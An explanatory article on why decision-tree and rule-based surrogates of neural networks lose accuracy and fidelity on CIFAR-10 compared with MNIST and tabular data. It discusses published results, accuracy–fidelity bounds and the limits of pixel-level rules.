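# Why rule-based surrogate models of neural networks lose accuracy on hard image tasks such as CIFAR-10

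## What a rule-based surrogate is and how it is scored

A rule-based surrogate is a decision tree or a set of if-then rules that imitates a trained neural network, called its teacher. Researchers build surrogates because a person can check a short rule by eye but can't follow the millions of multiplications inside a network. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on the subject, dates the first method to 1988, and finds that most methods suit shallow networks, which have few hidden layers.

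Surrogates often reproduce a network's decisions closely on small tables of data and on handwritten digits, but they do much worse on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

### CIFAR-10

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew CIFAR-10 from a larger collection of tiny images. It holds 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each set divided equally among ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A program that gives every image the same label is therefore right 10% of the time. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is stored as 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255.

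Neural networks now classify nearly all CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Krizhevsky lists early convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across the image, with 18% test error, or 11% when the training set also included altered copies of the images. The best current results come from networks first trained on other, much larger image collections. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 99.6% accuracy for a simple linear classifier on top of such a network. *Residual Feature-Reutilization Inception Network for Image Classification* (2024) lists another pretrained network at 99.7%, and its own network reached 98.35% without extra images.

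Differences between the highest accuracy scores mean little because some of the official labels are doubtful. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the test labels with about 50 human votes per image and found that the most common vote differed from the label on 0.8% of images, or about 80. A network with 99.6% accuracy disagrees with the official label on only 40 images, so it must match the label on at least half of those 80.

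A good teacher is also quick to train. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a small convolutional network that reaches 96% accuracy in about 25 seconds. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) cites a 2011 estimate of human accuracy at about 94%. The teacher in the worked example below, with 95% accuracy, is therefore ordinary by current standards.

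### Trees, rules and splits

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. An image starts at the root, each test sends it down one of two branches, and the leaf it reaches holds a class label. A toy tree for CIFAR-10, with pixel values rescaled from 0 to 1, might first test whether the blue value of the top-centre pixel exceeds 0.6. Images that fail go to a leaf marked "frog", and the rest go to a second test, whether the red value of the centre pixel exceeds 0.5, which separates "airplane" from "ship".

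Every path from the root to a leaf is a rule, and the conditions along the path become the "if" part. The toy tree gives three:

- IF top-centre blue > 0.6 AND centre red > 0.5 THEN airplane
- IF top-centre blue > 0.6 AND centre red ≤ 0.5 THEN ship
- IF top-centre blue ≤ 0.6 THEN frog

Merging rules can sometimes shorten the list. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020), a method for extracting rules from convolutional networks, merges two rules that reach the same conclusion and differ only in that one contains a condition and the other its opposite. If both leaves under the second test were labelled "airplane", the condition on the centre pixel would drop out and a single condition would remain. Without such mergers, a tree whose longest path has *d* tests can yield up to 2^*d* rules, or 1,024 for a depth of ten.

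A learning program grows a tree from the top down. It starts with all the training images, tries the available tests, keeps the one that leaves the classes least mixed in the two resulting groups, and repeats this within each group. A common measure of mixture is the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. It equals 0.9 when ten classes are equally common and 0 when only one class is left. With 3,072 inputs and 255 useful thresholds for each, the program has about 783,000 possible single-pixel tests at the root.

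All of those are axis-aligned splits, which compare one input with one threshold. An oblique split compares a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold, as in "0.7 × pixel A − 0.4 × pixel B > 0.1". The names describe how each split divides the space whose axes are the inputs. An axis-aligned split cuts at a right angle to one axis, while an oblique split can cut at any angle. "Pixel A is brighter than pixel B" takes one oblique split (A − B > 0), but axis-aligned splits can only approximate it with a staircase of many small cuts. Oblique splits are harder to read, since one on a CIFAR-10 image may have 3,072 weights. A convolutional split computes its test by sliding small learned filters over the image.

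Rules can also be learned without a tree. RIPPER, a rule learner from 1995, adds one rule at a time, choosing the conjunction (a chain of conditions joined by "and") that accounts for most of the remaining examples. El Mekkaoui and colleagues also describe M-of-N rules, which apply when at least *m* out of *n* conditions hold. These can be compact because "at least three of these five" would take ten ordinary rules to write out.

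Every image satisfies exactly one of the rules taken from a decision tree. Rules from another source may overlap, which requires a way to resolve conflicts, or leave some images unmatched, which requires a default label. Coverage is the share of images that match at least one rule. It matters because a rule set can be accurate on the images it covers but cover few of them. Suppose the rules cover 60% of the test set and are right on 90% of those images, and the default label is right on 10% of the rest. Overall accuracy is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

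### How researchers extract rules from a network

Since the 1990s, researchers have classified extraction methods by how much they use the teacher's internal workings. A pedagogical method uses only the teacher's outputs, so any classifier can serve as the teacher. The method runs the teacher on a collection of images, records the label the teacher gives each one, and fits a tree or rule set to those pairs. The images do not need human labels, so Trepan, a tree-extraction method from the 1990s, generates new inputs.

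A decompositional method reads the teacher's weights or the activity of its hidden units. The classic form finds rules for each hidden and output unit separately, then chains them together by replacing every mention of a hidden unit with the conditions that switch it on, until only inputs remain. *CGXPLAIN* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) points out that inputs can rarely express a hidden layer perfectly, so each substitution introduces an error that carries through the layers. Its method starts with a pedagogical rule set, uses the hidden layers to predict where that set disagrees with the teacher, rewrites the resulting rules directly in terms of the inputs, and keeps only those that improve the match with the teacher.

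Many methods mix the two approaches. ERIC treats a convolutional filter as "on" for an image when its total activity exceeds its average over the training images. It then grows trees that predict the on-off states of one layer's filters, and finally the class, from the states of the layer before. It leaves the earlier layers as a black box, so the conditions in its rules refer to filters, and Townsend and colleagues have to work out what each filter responds to from the images that activate it most.

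Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation is meant to describe the teacher's behaviour on all inputs. A local explanation covers a single prediction, for example by marking the part of one photograph that led to the label "ship". Even if it is right about that photograph, it may be useless for the next one. Rule-based surrogates are usually global, although the path that one image takes through a tree can also serve as a local explanation. That path shows how the tree reached its decision, so it explains the teacher's decision only to the extent that the two work alike.

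### Accuracy and fidelity

Two scores are central to this comparison. Accuracy is the share of test images that receive their true label. Fidelity is the share on which the surrogate and the teacher give the same label, whether or not that label is true. For *n* test images,

fidelity = (number of images with surrogate label = teacher label) / *n*.

Fidelity and accuracy can differ. Hemker and colleagues found very high fidelity but fairly low accuracy on FICO, one of their five datasets, because the network itself did poorly and the rules reproduced its mistakes. Such a rule set is still a successful explanation of the network.

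The teacher's accuracy *a* and the fidelity *f* still set a lower bound on the surrogate's accuracy *s* when all three are measured on the same images. The teacher is wrong on a share 1 − *a* of the images, and the surrogate disagrees with the teacher on a share 1 − *f*. Even if these two groups do not overlap, the teacher is right and the surrogate agrees with it on a share *a* + *f* − 1. The surrogate is right on all of those images, so *s* is at least *a* + *f* − 1.

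For the upper limit, consider how the surrogate can be right. Either the teacher is right and the surrogate agrees, or the teacher is wrong and the surrogate disagrees. An image on which only one of the two things holds (teacher right, or surrogate in agreement) is an image the surrogate gets wrong. Since the first holds for a share *a* and the second for a share *f*, they must come apart on at least |*a* − *f*| of the images. Together:

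*a* + *f* − 1 ≤ *s* ≤ 1 − |*a* − *f*|

If a teacher has accuracy 0.95 and its surrogate has fidelity 0.80, then on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 the teacher makes 500 errors and the surrogate disagrees with it on 2,000 images. The surrogate's accuracy depends on how many of the teacher's 500 errors are among those 2,000 images.

| Test images | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher right, surrogate agrees | 7,500 | 8,000 |
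| Teacher right, surrogate disagrees | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Teacher wrong, surrogate agrees | 500 | 0 |
| Teacher wrong, surrogate gives the true label | 0 | 500 |
| Surrogate accuracy | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The surrogate's accuracy is lowest if it copies all of the teacher's mistakes and highest if it corrects them all. If it agreed with the teacher 80% of the time both on images the teacher gets right and on those it gets wrong, its accuracy would be 0.76 to 0.77, near the bottom of the range. Agreement is probably lower on the images the teacher gets wrong, since many of them are hard or ambiguous, and that would raise the surrogate's accuracy somewhat.

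Accuracy and fidelity also differ by at most the teacher's error rate. If the teacher's accuracy is 0.95, they are within five percentage points of each other, and if it is 0.996, they are within 0.4 points. So when a paper uses a strong CIFAR-10 teacher and reports only one of the two scores, readers can closely estimate the other.

The inequality also holds with *s* and *f* exchanged. In one experiment on photographs of roads, Townsend and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 90.2% for the network and 81.6% for the extracted rules. From these two accuracies alone, the fidelity must be between 0.718 and 0.914. The range is wider here because the network makes more mistakes.

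Neither score shows whether the surrogate reaches its labels the same way the teacher does. When inputs are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, two models can agree on the label while relying on different inputs. Hemker and colleagues therefore also compare which inputs matter most to each model. Legibility needs a separate measure, usually the number of rules or the total number of conditions in them. Many surrogates with high fidelity have thousands of rules, which is too many to be legible.

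### Trees trained on the true labels

Many published results for trees on CIFAR-10 come from trees fitted to the true labels, without a teacher network. Such a tree is not a surrogate, because its training does not depend on any particular network. If it agrees with a network, that is because both have learned something about the photographs.

The tree's accuracy still indicates how much of the task a tree of that form and size can learn from those inputs. It also limits the tree's fidelity to any given teacher, through the inequality. For example, a tree with 50% accuracy matches a teacher with 95% accuracy on between 45% and 55% of test images.

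A network usually labels its own training images even more accurately than new ones (the road-scene network scored 98.5% on its training images), so a surrogate fitted to the teacher's labels on those images learns from almost the same data as a tree fitted to the true labels. The training data differ more when the teacher also labels additional images or provides its full output probabilities, as in distillation. A surrogate with that help may beat a tree trained on the true labels, so the tree's score is a reasonable first estimate of what a surrogate can reach, but not an upper limit.

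## How far rules and trees fall behind on CIFAR-10

### Trees trained on raw pixels

In *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data*, Bertsimas, Everest and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of tree on pixel values and true labels, without a teacher. They compared them on CIFAR-10 and two easier datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). The easier datasets each have ten classes, 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Their images are 28 by 28 grey pixels, so each has 784 input values, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

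Three of the models are standard. CART grows a single tree of axis-aligned splits. A random forest grows many trees, each on a random sample of the data, and combines their votes. XGBoost adds trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain.

The other two models are soft decision trees. At every node, an image goes down both branches with weights that add up to 1, and the tree's output is a weighted average over all its leaves. The output therefore changes smoothly as the splits change, so gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, can adjust all the splits at once. One tree has oblique splits, each with a weight for every pixel value. The other has convolutional splits, where each node applies one filter, replaces negative results with zero, keeps the highest value in every 2-by-2 block, and compares a weighted sum of those values with a threshold.

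The table gives test accuracy in percent. The last row is the best network result that Bertsimas and colleagues cite for each collection.

| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART (one axis-aligned tree) | 86.00 | 79.97 | 30.46 |
| Random forest | 94.18 | 84.42 | 43.03 |
| XGBoost | 97.74 | 90.81 | 55.41 |
| Soft tree, oblique splits | 98.61 | 90.55 | 53.29 |
| Soft tree, convolutional splits | 98.87 | 92.21 | 68.64 |
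| Best network cited | 99.87 | 96.91 | 99.5 |

CART is 14 percentage points behind the best network on MNIST, 17 on Fashion-MNIST and 69 on CIFAR-10. Convolutional splits narrow these gaps to 1, 5 and 31 points. The inequality between accuracy and fidelity implies that CART would agree with a teacher that is 95% accurate on 25% to 35% of CIFAR-10 test images, and the convolutional tree on 64% to 74%.

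XGBoost beats CART by 25 points on CIFAR-10, but its answer is a sum over many trees, so no single path explains it. The soft trees are single trees, but they are also hard to read because each leaf holds a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of all the pixel values for every class. On CIFAR-10, a tree of depth ten with oblique splits has about 35 million weights (1,023 splits with one weighted sum each and 1,024 leaves with ten each, at 3,073 numbers per sum).

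An image also reaches every leaf of a soft tree with some weight. In a convolutional tree with 16 leaves, Bertsimas and colleagues found that the five heaviest leaves carried half of the weight for only 10% of validation images. Adding a training penalty for spreading an image over many leaves raised that share of images to 85% and accuracy from 58.62% to 60.58%. With 256 leaves, the same penalty lowered accuracy from 67.54% to 66.14%, and it still took the 50 heaviest leaves to carry half of the weight for 83% of the images. The 68.64% in the table is therefore well above what a short list of readable rules has achieved from pixels.

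### Accuracy by depth

Bertsimas and colleagues trained five soft trees of each type at every depth from four to ten and reported the average CIFAR-10 accuracy for four of those depths. They also extended each finished tree by repeatedly splitting the leaf with the largest remaining error. The "extended" columns show the result of adding 8 leaves at depth four, 16 at depth six and 32 at depths eight and ten.

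| Depth | Leaves | Oblique | Oblique, extended | Convolutional | Convolutional, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 47.18 | 48.92 | 58.05 | 60.82 |
| 6 | 64 | 51.13 | 52.20 | 64.56 | 65.74 |
| 8 | 256 | 52.02 | 53.12 | 66.93 | 67.86 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 52.79 | 53.43 | 67.74 | 68.3 |

Growing a tree from 16 to 1,024 leaves raises accuracy by about 6 points with oblique splits and 10 with convolutional ones. Going from depth eight to depth ten quadruples the number of leaves but adds less than one point for either type. At every depth, convolutional trees are 11 to 15 points more accurate than oblique trees, so a convolutional tree with 16 leaves is more accurate than an oblique tree with 1,024.

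Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that the number of classes is a key difficulty. To test this, they trained convolutional trees to separate one CIFAR-10 class from the other nine and measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image of the class above a random image of another class. Guessing gives 50%. Average AUC ranged from 84.75% for cats to 95.92% for ships. These figures are not comparable with the 68.64% ten-class accuracy, because a ten-class answer is right only if the true class outscores all nine others. A model that got each of nine independent comparisons right 95% of the time would get all nine right only 63% of the time. High AUC for single classes is therefore compatible with modest ten-class accuracy, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether the trees handle two-class problems any better.

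Trees can classify some photographs accurately. On Celeb-A, a collection of pictures of people, CART scored 85.18% and the convolutional tree 97.00% at telling men from women, although the images had over nine times as many pixels as those in CIFAR-10. Guessing gives 50% on this task, which makes a high score easier to reach than on CIFAR-10, but the convolutional tree misclassified only 3% of the images.

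Bertsimas and colleagues examined one CIFAR-10 tree by generating images that drove a node's response as high or as low as possible. One node separated blue backgrounds from blue objects, which helps to tell animals from vehicles. Many other nodes also sorted images by colour, while few picked out shapes or patterns. Each node applies its filter directly to the original image, so filters can't build on one another's results as the layers of a deep network do. Bertsimas and colleagues think this probably explains the gap.

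### Rules extracted from a CIFAR-10 network

In *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) tested a rule-based surrogate by extracting rules from convolutional networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FER2013. FER2013 contains 48 by 48 grayscale face images, which they divided into "happy" and "non-happy".

Their method for CIFAR-10 begins with a small network that classifies patches. Every 7 by 7 pixel square of a photograph is a patch, which gives 26 × 26 = 676 overlapping patches per image and 33.8 million in the training set. The network takes a patch's pixels and position, and outputs a probability for each of the ten classes. It classifies only 33% of test patches correctly, because such a small square rarely shows what the whole photograph contains. Its outputs are still useful in the next step, which combines an image's 6,760 patch probabilities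 with its 3,072 pixel values, for a total of 9,832 inputs.

The teacher is a second network, trained on all of these inputs. One branch, a 16-layer convolutional network called VGG-16, processes the photograph. A smaller convolutional branch processes the patch probabilities, and a few final layers combine the two. The teacher reached 92.65% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. VGG-16 alone averaged 92.87% over ten runs, so preparing the teacher for rule extraction barely reduced its accuracy.

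A quantised layer between the inputs and the two branches rescales each input and rounds it to one of about a hundred levels. The rest of the network receives the same signal for any two values on the same level, so the teacher's answer can change only where an input crosses from one level to the next. The rules take their thresholds from these crossing points, of which there are about 983,000 (9,832 inputs with 100 steps each). Each condition compares a single pixel value or patch probability with one threshold.

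Bologna, Boutay and colleagues (2025), in *Fidex and FidexGlo*, describe the covering algorithm that turns these thresholds into rules:

1. Take one training image and start with an empty rule, which applies to every image.
2. Add the condition that most increases the rule's fidelity, which here means the share of the training images it covers that have the same teacher label as the chosen image.
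3. Repeat until that share reaches 100% or the rule has reached a maximum length.
4. Do the same for every other training image, which gives 50,000 rules for CIFAR-10.
5. Rank the rules by how many training images they cover, and keep them from the top down until every training image has at least one rule.

To save time, the algorithm skips a random part of the inputs and thresholds at each step. Its running time still grows with the square of the number of training images, because it builds a rule for each image and checks it against all the other images. Extracting the rules took about 52 hours on 48 processors for CIFAR-10 and about 8 hours for MNIST.

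Boutay and colleagues report these results, with accuracy, fidelity and unmatched images as percentages of the test set:

| | MNIST | FER2013 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher accuracy | 99.61 | 92.46 | 92.65 |
| Rule accuracy | 98.82 | 86.21 | 72.79 |
| Fidelity | 99.05 | 91.49 | 76.55 |
| Number of rules | 1,825 | 7,277 | 22,233 |
| Average conditions per rule | 3.18 | 3.75 | 3.98 |
| Average training images covered per rule | 473.05 | 23.38 | 6.22 |
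| Images matching no rule | 2.13 | 16.01 | 24.42 |

The rules have only three or four conditions on all three datasets, but their number and coverage vary. One MNIST rule for the digit 0 requires high "0" probabilities in three patches and a low value at one pixel. It covers 3,362 training images, more than half of the zeros, and makes no errors on the training or test set. CIFAR-10 needs about one rule for every two training images. One of its truck rules combines patches that resemble parts of a truck with a patch that has some probability of "frog", probably because of its colours, and another with some probability of "ship". That rule covers seven training images and one test image. It labels the test image correctly where the teacher does not, which improves accuracy but reduces fidelity to the teacher.

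Boutay and colleagues attribute the large rule set to how varied the photographs are: a cat may appear at any position, scale or angle, while digits and faces are mostly centred. They also note that every rule must match the teacher perfectly on the training images it covers.

### What the rules achieve without the teacher

The published fidelity and accuracy for CIFAR-10 overstate how well the rules perform. When a test image matches no rule, Boutay and colleagues count the rule set as agreeing with the teacher. HES-XPLAIN's *The FidexGloStats*, which documents the research group's software, describes the same approach for accuracy, in which such an image counts as correct if the teacher is correct. Almost a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images match no rule, so they are scored using the teacher's own answer.

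The published figures contain enough information to remove those images. The results below are calculated from the paper's numbers, and Boutay and colleagues do not report them.

The rule set agrees with the teacher on 7,655 of the 10,000 test images, but 2,442 of these agreements come from images that match no rule. In the other 5,213 agreements, or 52% of the test set, a rule gives the teacher's label. Since 7,558 images match at least one rule, fidelity on the covered images is 5,213 / 7,558, or 69%.

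Accuracy takes one more step, because the teacher is not always right on the images without a rule. The paper gives the teacher's accuracy on two groups:

- On all 7,655 images where rule set and teacher agree, it is 93.95%, which makes 7,192 correct labels.
- On the 5,213 images where an actual rule agrees with the teacher, it is 95.61%, which makes 4,984 correct labels.

The published rule accuracy of 72.79% corresponds to 7,279 correct labels, of which 2,208 came from the default. The rules themselves produced the other 5,071, so they label about 51% of the test set correctly. This fits the inequality between accuracy and fidelity, which limits a surrogate's accuracy to between 45% and 59% when it matches a 92.65% accurate teacher on 52% of images.

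| Percent of test set | MNIST | FER2013 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, published | 99.05 | 91.49 | 76.55 |
| Fidelity, without default | 96.92 | 75.48 | 52.13 |
| Accuracy, published | 98.82 | 86.21 | 72.79 |
| Accuracy, without default | 96.76 | 71.80 | 50.71 |

The correction is small for MNIST, where nearly every image matches a rule, and about 22 points for CIFAR-10. A fixed default label would recover roughly two of those points, since it would be right on about a tenth of the unmatched images. The rules would then be about as accurate as the soft tree with oblique splits.

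Even the 51% figure depends partly on the teacher's labels. On average, a CIFAR-10 image activates 1.96 rules that match the teacher's label and 0.94 that do not. When the activated rules conflict, the algorithm keeps only those that match. Someone who had only the rules would need another way to choose, such as a majority vote, and would sometimes arrive at a different label.

On a further 6.46% of test images, the activated rules contradict one another and none matches the teacher. This figure follows from the explainability rate, which HES-XPLAIN defines as the share of images with a rule that matches the correct class or with rules that all agree. "Correct" here means faithful to the teacher, a reading that the FER2013 results support. FER2013 has only two classes, so any two conflicting rules must include one that matches the teacher. The explainability rate and the share of images without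 a rule should therefore add up to 100%, and they do (83.99% and 16.01%). The paper's definition of fidelity applies the default only to images with no activated rule. If the software also applied it to these conflicting cases, the share of the test set on which a rule matches the teacher would fall from 52% to 46%.

Boutay and colleagues use the default because their algorithm can build a new rule for any single image for which the rule set has no usable rule, so a user can always get some explanation. But building that rule requires the teacher's label for the image, and the explanation is local. The scores without the default better measure how well a fixed set of rules describes the whole network.

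All of these figures come from a single run because the full procedure is slow. Boutay and colleagues expect little variation between runs, and earlier results support this. When Bologna and colleagues repeated a similar extraction ten times with new networks, fidelity had a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points on MNIST and about 0.7 on FER2013. Variation of that size would barely change the gap of about 42 points between the rules and their teacher network on CIFAR-10.

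### Surrogates that use only pixels

This study does not measure how well a surrogate could do with pixels alone, because its rules can use patch probabilities. Those probabilities come from a neural network that the rules do not explain. Bologna and colleagues remark that researchers have rarely applied rule extraction to convolutional networks. They used the same covering algorithm on pixel values only, but they tested it on MNIST, FER2013 and photographs of building surfaces with and without cracks, not on CIFAR-10.

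On MNIST, the pixel rules reached 96.4% fidelity to a VGG-based teacher, with about 6,060 rules and 5.6 conditions per rule. The patch method reached 99.05% with less than a third as many rules. On FER2013, the pixel rules had higher fidelity, at 93.06% with 6,765 rules, compared with 91.49% and 7,277 rules for the patch method. The two studies used different teachers, so small differences in these scores may have causes other than the use of pixels or patches.

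The crack photographs were the easiest of the three, with 99.3% fidelity from about 1,100 rules. Bologna and colleagues found that many rules for the "crack" class tested for a dark spot near the middle of the picture and a bright one elsewhere, which takes only a few pixel values. CIFAR-10 classes have no comparable pattern in fixed positions. The CART result of 30.46% is a rough guide to the accuracy of single-pixel conditions on CIFAR-10, but it comes from a different learning algorithm trained on true labels, so a pixel-only surrogate of a CIFAR-10 teacher might score somewhat higher or lower.

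### Tests on small tables

Recent papers on rule extraction still report success on data far simpler than photographs. *CORTEX* (Kopanja, Savić and Longo, 2025) tested a tree-based method on eight tables with 1,000 to 8,124 rows and 8 to 22 input columns. The networks it extracted rules from had one or two hidden layers. The tables came from an earlier comparison that chose datasets partly to avoid the "curse of dimensionality", the difficulty of learning from data with very many inputs. This criterion disfavors image collections. On a table of credit applicants, CORTEX produced 12 rules on average, with about four conditions each.

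The four established extraction methods in that comparison, including Trepan, date from the 1990s to 2011. Kopanja and colleagues chose them because researchers still use them as benchmarks. Reusing them makes new results easy to compare with old ones, but it also keeps the tests close to the problems the older methods were built for.

In *Bern2Edge*, El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted rules from small networks to run on low-power chips. Their rule experiments used Adult, a census table with 48,842 rows and 14 inputs, and MAGIC, a table of telescope measurements with 19,020 rows and 10 inputs. Bologna and colleagues tested their algorithm on four tables of 150 to 683 rows and mostly found fidelity above 97%. These papers are consistent with El Mekkaoui and colleagues' finding that most extraction methods suit shallow networks, though so few papers can't represent the whole field.

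*Bern2Edge* also reports scores more clearly. El-Din and colleagues list coverage and accuracy on the covered rows separately, and send unmatched rows to a small decision tree instead of the original network. On Adult, 29 to 85 rules covered 78% to 96% of the test rows and were right on 85% to 87% of those. With the tree handling the rest, total accuracy was 1.2 to 2.6 points below the network's. By the same measures, the 22,233 CIFAR-10 rules of Boutay and colleagues cover 76% of the images and are right on 67% of those.

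## The view that pixels are the wrong inputs for rules

Rules suit tables partly because every column has a fixed meaning. A rule about the Adult census data can test a person's age, and age alone is informative about income. A CIFAR-10 photograph is also a row of numbers, but none of its 3,072 columns keeps the same meaning from one photograph to the next. One explanation for the lower accuracy on images is therefore that pixels are poor inputs, not that rules are inadequate. If a decision tree could test "has wheels" or "has fur", it might separate the ten classes with a few short rules.

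*Making decision trees accurate again* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a decision tree for menu items, where one split tests whether the dish has a bun. Images have far more inputs, and no single pixel is as informative as knowing whether a dish has a bun. The paper puts the accuracy gap between trees and networks at up to 40 percentage points on a collection of small photographs with 200 classes.

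### Why a single pixel carries little information

The centre pixel of a cat photograph may show black fur, white fur, an eye or the sofa behind the cat. A different part of the scene lands on that pixel if the photographer aims slightly further left or steps closer, or if the cat turns its head. Lighting changes all the pixel values together, so a threshold that separates fur from background in one photograph may fall within the range of fur values in another. A white cat on a dark sofa can have the same outline as a black cat on a white bed, but every brightness comparison between cat and background is reversed.

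Single pixels still carry some information. Sky and water are often blue and tend to fill the same parts of the picture, which is probably one reason why a plain decision tree trained on raw pixels scores about 30% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing.

Most of these problems don't arise with the handwritten digits in MNIST, which are centred, scaled to a similar size and all stored as light strokes on a dark background. The middle pixel is therefore usually dark in a 0 and bright in a 1, so a threshold on that pixel tells many 0s from 1s.

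### Two pixels that differ

A small artificial task shows how single-pixel tests can fail completely. Suppose every pixel value is either 0 (dark) or 1 (bright), chosen at random and independently of the others. The class depends on only two pixels, A and B. An image is classed as "edge" if A and B differ and "flat" if they match. The first class is called "edge" because neighbouring pixels that differ mark an edge in a photograph, whichever is brighter.

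Half of all images are edges. Among the images with A = 1, half are edges (B = 0) and half are flat (B = 1). The images with A = 0 are also half edges and half flat. Splitting on A therefore leaves the class mixture unchanged in both groups, and the Gini index stays at 0.5. Splitting on B does not lower it either. Yet a tree that tests A and then B classifies every image correctly with four leaves.

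A greedy program chooses each split by its immediate benefit, so it is no more likely to start with A or B than with any other input. In a finite training set, every input separates the classes slightly by accident, and the program picks the one that happens to separate them best. With 3,072 inputs, the chance that this is A or B is 1 in 1,536, and it stays about the same at each later split until one of the two is chosen. A tree of depth ten has 1,023 splits, so on average fewer than one of them would use A or B, and that split would probably be so deep that few of the images reach it.

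The greedy search is part of the problem here, because a program that tried pairs of tests would find the solution. But CIFAR-10 has about 783,000 single-pixel tests, which form about 300 billion pairs, and a class that depended on three or four pixels would need a much larger search. With a better input, such as a column that recorded whether A and B differ, a single split would be enough.

Oblique splits also solve this task. The test "A − B > 0.5" picks out the images where A is bright and B is dark, which are all edges. This lowers the average Gini index from 0.5 to 0.33, so a program that considers oblique splits has a useful first split. A second test, "B − A > 0.5", picks out the remaining edges.

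### A pattern that can appear anywhere

Oblique splits do not solve the problem of position. Suppose that a class depends on a pattern of 5 by 5 pixels, such as a wheel or an eye, that can appear anywhere in a 32 by 32 image. The pattern's top-left corner can be in any of 28 rows and 28 columns, which gives 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions. A rule with conditions on particular pixels matches the pattern in only one position, so covering them all takes up to 784 versions of the rule, each with up to 25 conditions for a greyscale image. Fewer versions are needed if the pattern stays in one part of the image, as wheels mostly do.

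A sliding filter needs one set of 25 weights. It computes the same weighted sum at all 784 places. A single test then checks whether the largest sum exceeds a threshold.

An oblique split can combine the 25 conditions for one place into a single weighted sum, but it still has one fixed weight for each pixel. Adding together the weights for all 784 places does not help, because any pixel at least four pixels from the border would take each of the 25 positions within the pattern once, so its total weight would be the sum of all 25 filter weights. All 576 such pixels would have the same total, so the split would measure little more than the image's overall brightness. For an edge-detecting filter, whose positive and negative weights usually cancel, the total would be zero.

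The sliding filter works because it takes the maximum before combining the places, and no weighted sum of pixels can reproduce that step. A tree with oblique splits can test the places one after another, but it may again need up to 784 splits. Convolutional splits avoid this, which is consistent with the pixel experiments of Bertsimas and colleagues, where they outperformed oblique splits.

Learning the pattern separately for each place also takes more data. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, proved this for three kinds of network on an artificial task. Each image consists of *k* patches with *d* values each. One random patch contains a fixed pattern or its negative, all values carry random noise, and the label records which of the two versions is present. The number of training images needed grows as follows, leaving out constant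 and logarithmic factors and a factor for the amount of noise:

| Network | Weights in the first layer | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Every unit has a weight for every input | at least *k*²*d* |
| Locally connected | Each unit sees one patch and has its own weights | at least *kd*, at most *k*(*k* + *d*) |
| Convolutional | Each unit sees one patch and all share the same weights | at most *k* + *d* |

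Lahoti and colleagues explain the differences by what each network must learn. A fully connected network must learn where the patches are and then learn the pattern separately in each one, and each of these tasks multiplies the number of images needed by *k*. A locally connected network has the patches built in, and a convolutional one also learns the pattern from all patches jointly. For 36 patches of 25 values, the expressions give at least 32,400 for the fully connected network, between 900 and 2,196 for the locally connected one, and at most 61 for the convolutional one. These are not actual numbers of images, because the expressions omit some factors, but they show how quickly the requirements diverge.

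The theorem is about networks trained by methods such as gradient descent, not trees. It is still relevant to oblique splits because each unit in the first layer of a fully connected network also computes a weighted sum of all the inputs. A soft tree with oblique splits, which also learns by gradient descent, probably has a similar disadvantage.

Sharing weights matters less when the pattern stays in one place. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) proves that locally connected networks, which do not share weights, learn as well as convolutional ones when labels depend on a short run of neighbouring inputs. That fits the better results on centred digits, where a given stroke is nearly always in the same area.

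A sliding filter handles only changes in position. Detecting a wheel that is twice as large or seen at an angle requires another filter, or more layers that combine the results of several filters.

### Features from small patches

If the inputs are the main problem, better inputs should help even a very simple classifier. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, tested several kinds of patch features on CIFAR-10. Their best method worked as follows:

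1. Cut random 6 by 6 pixel patches from the training images, ignoring the labels.
2. Subtract each patch's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which removes differences in brightness and contrast. Then "whiten" the patches, a rescaling that removes the correlation between neighbouring pixels.
3. Sort the patches into 1,600 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each patch to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats.
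4. Slide a 6 by 6 window over each image, one pixel at a time, and compare the patch at each of the 27 × 27 = 729 positions with all the cluster centres.
5. Add up the results within each quarter of the image, which gives 4 × 1,600 = 6,400 numbers.
6. Train a linear classifier on these numbers and the true labels.

They compared patches with cluster centres in two ways. The "hard" version gives a 1 to the nearest centre and a 0 to all others, so each of the 6,400 inputs counts the patches in one quarter of the image that are closest to a particular centre. The "triangle" version gives each centre the value max(0, *μ* − *z*), where *z* is its distance from the patch and *μ* is the patch's average distance from all centres. About half of the values are then zero, and the rest are larger for closer centres.

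The hard version reached 68.6% accuracy and the triangle version 77.9%, or 79.6% with 4,000 clusters. For raw pixels, Coates and colleagues cite Krizhevsky's earlier result of 37.3%. The patch features therefore added 31 to 42 points, even though they contain no information that the pixels lack and the clustering used no labels.

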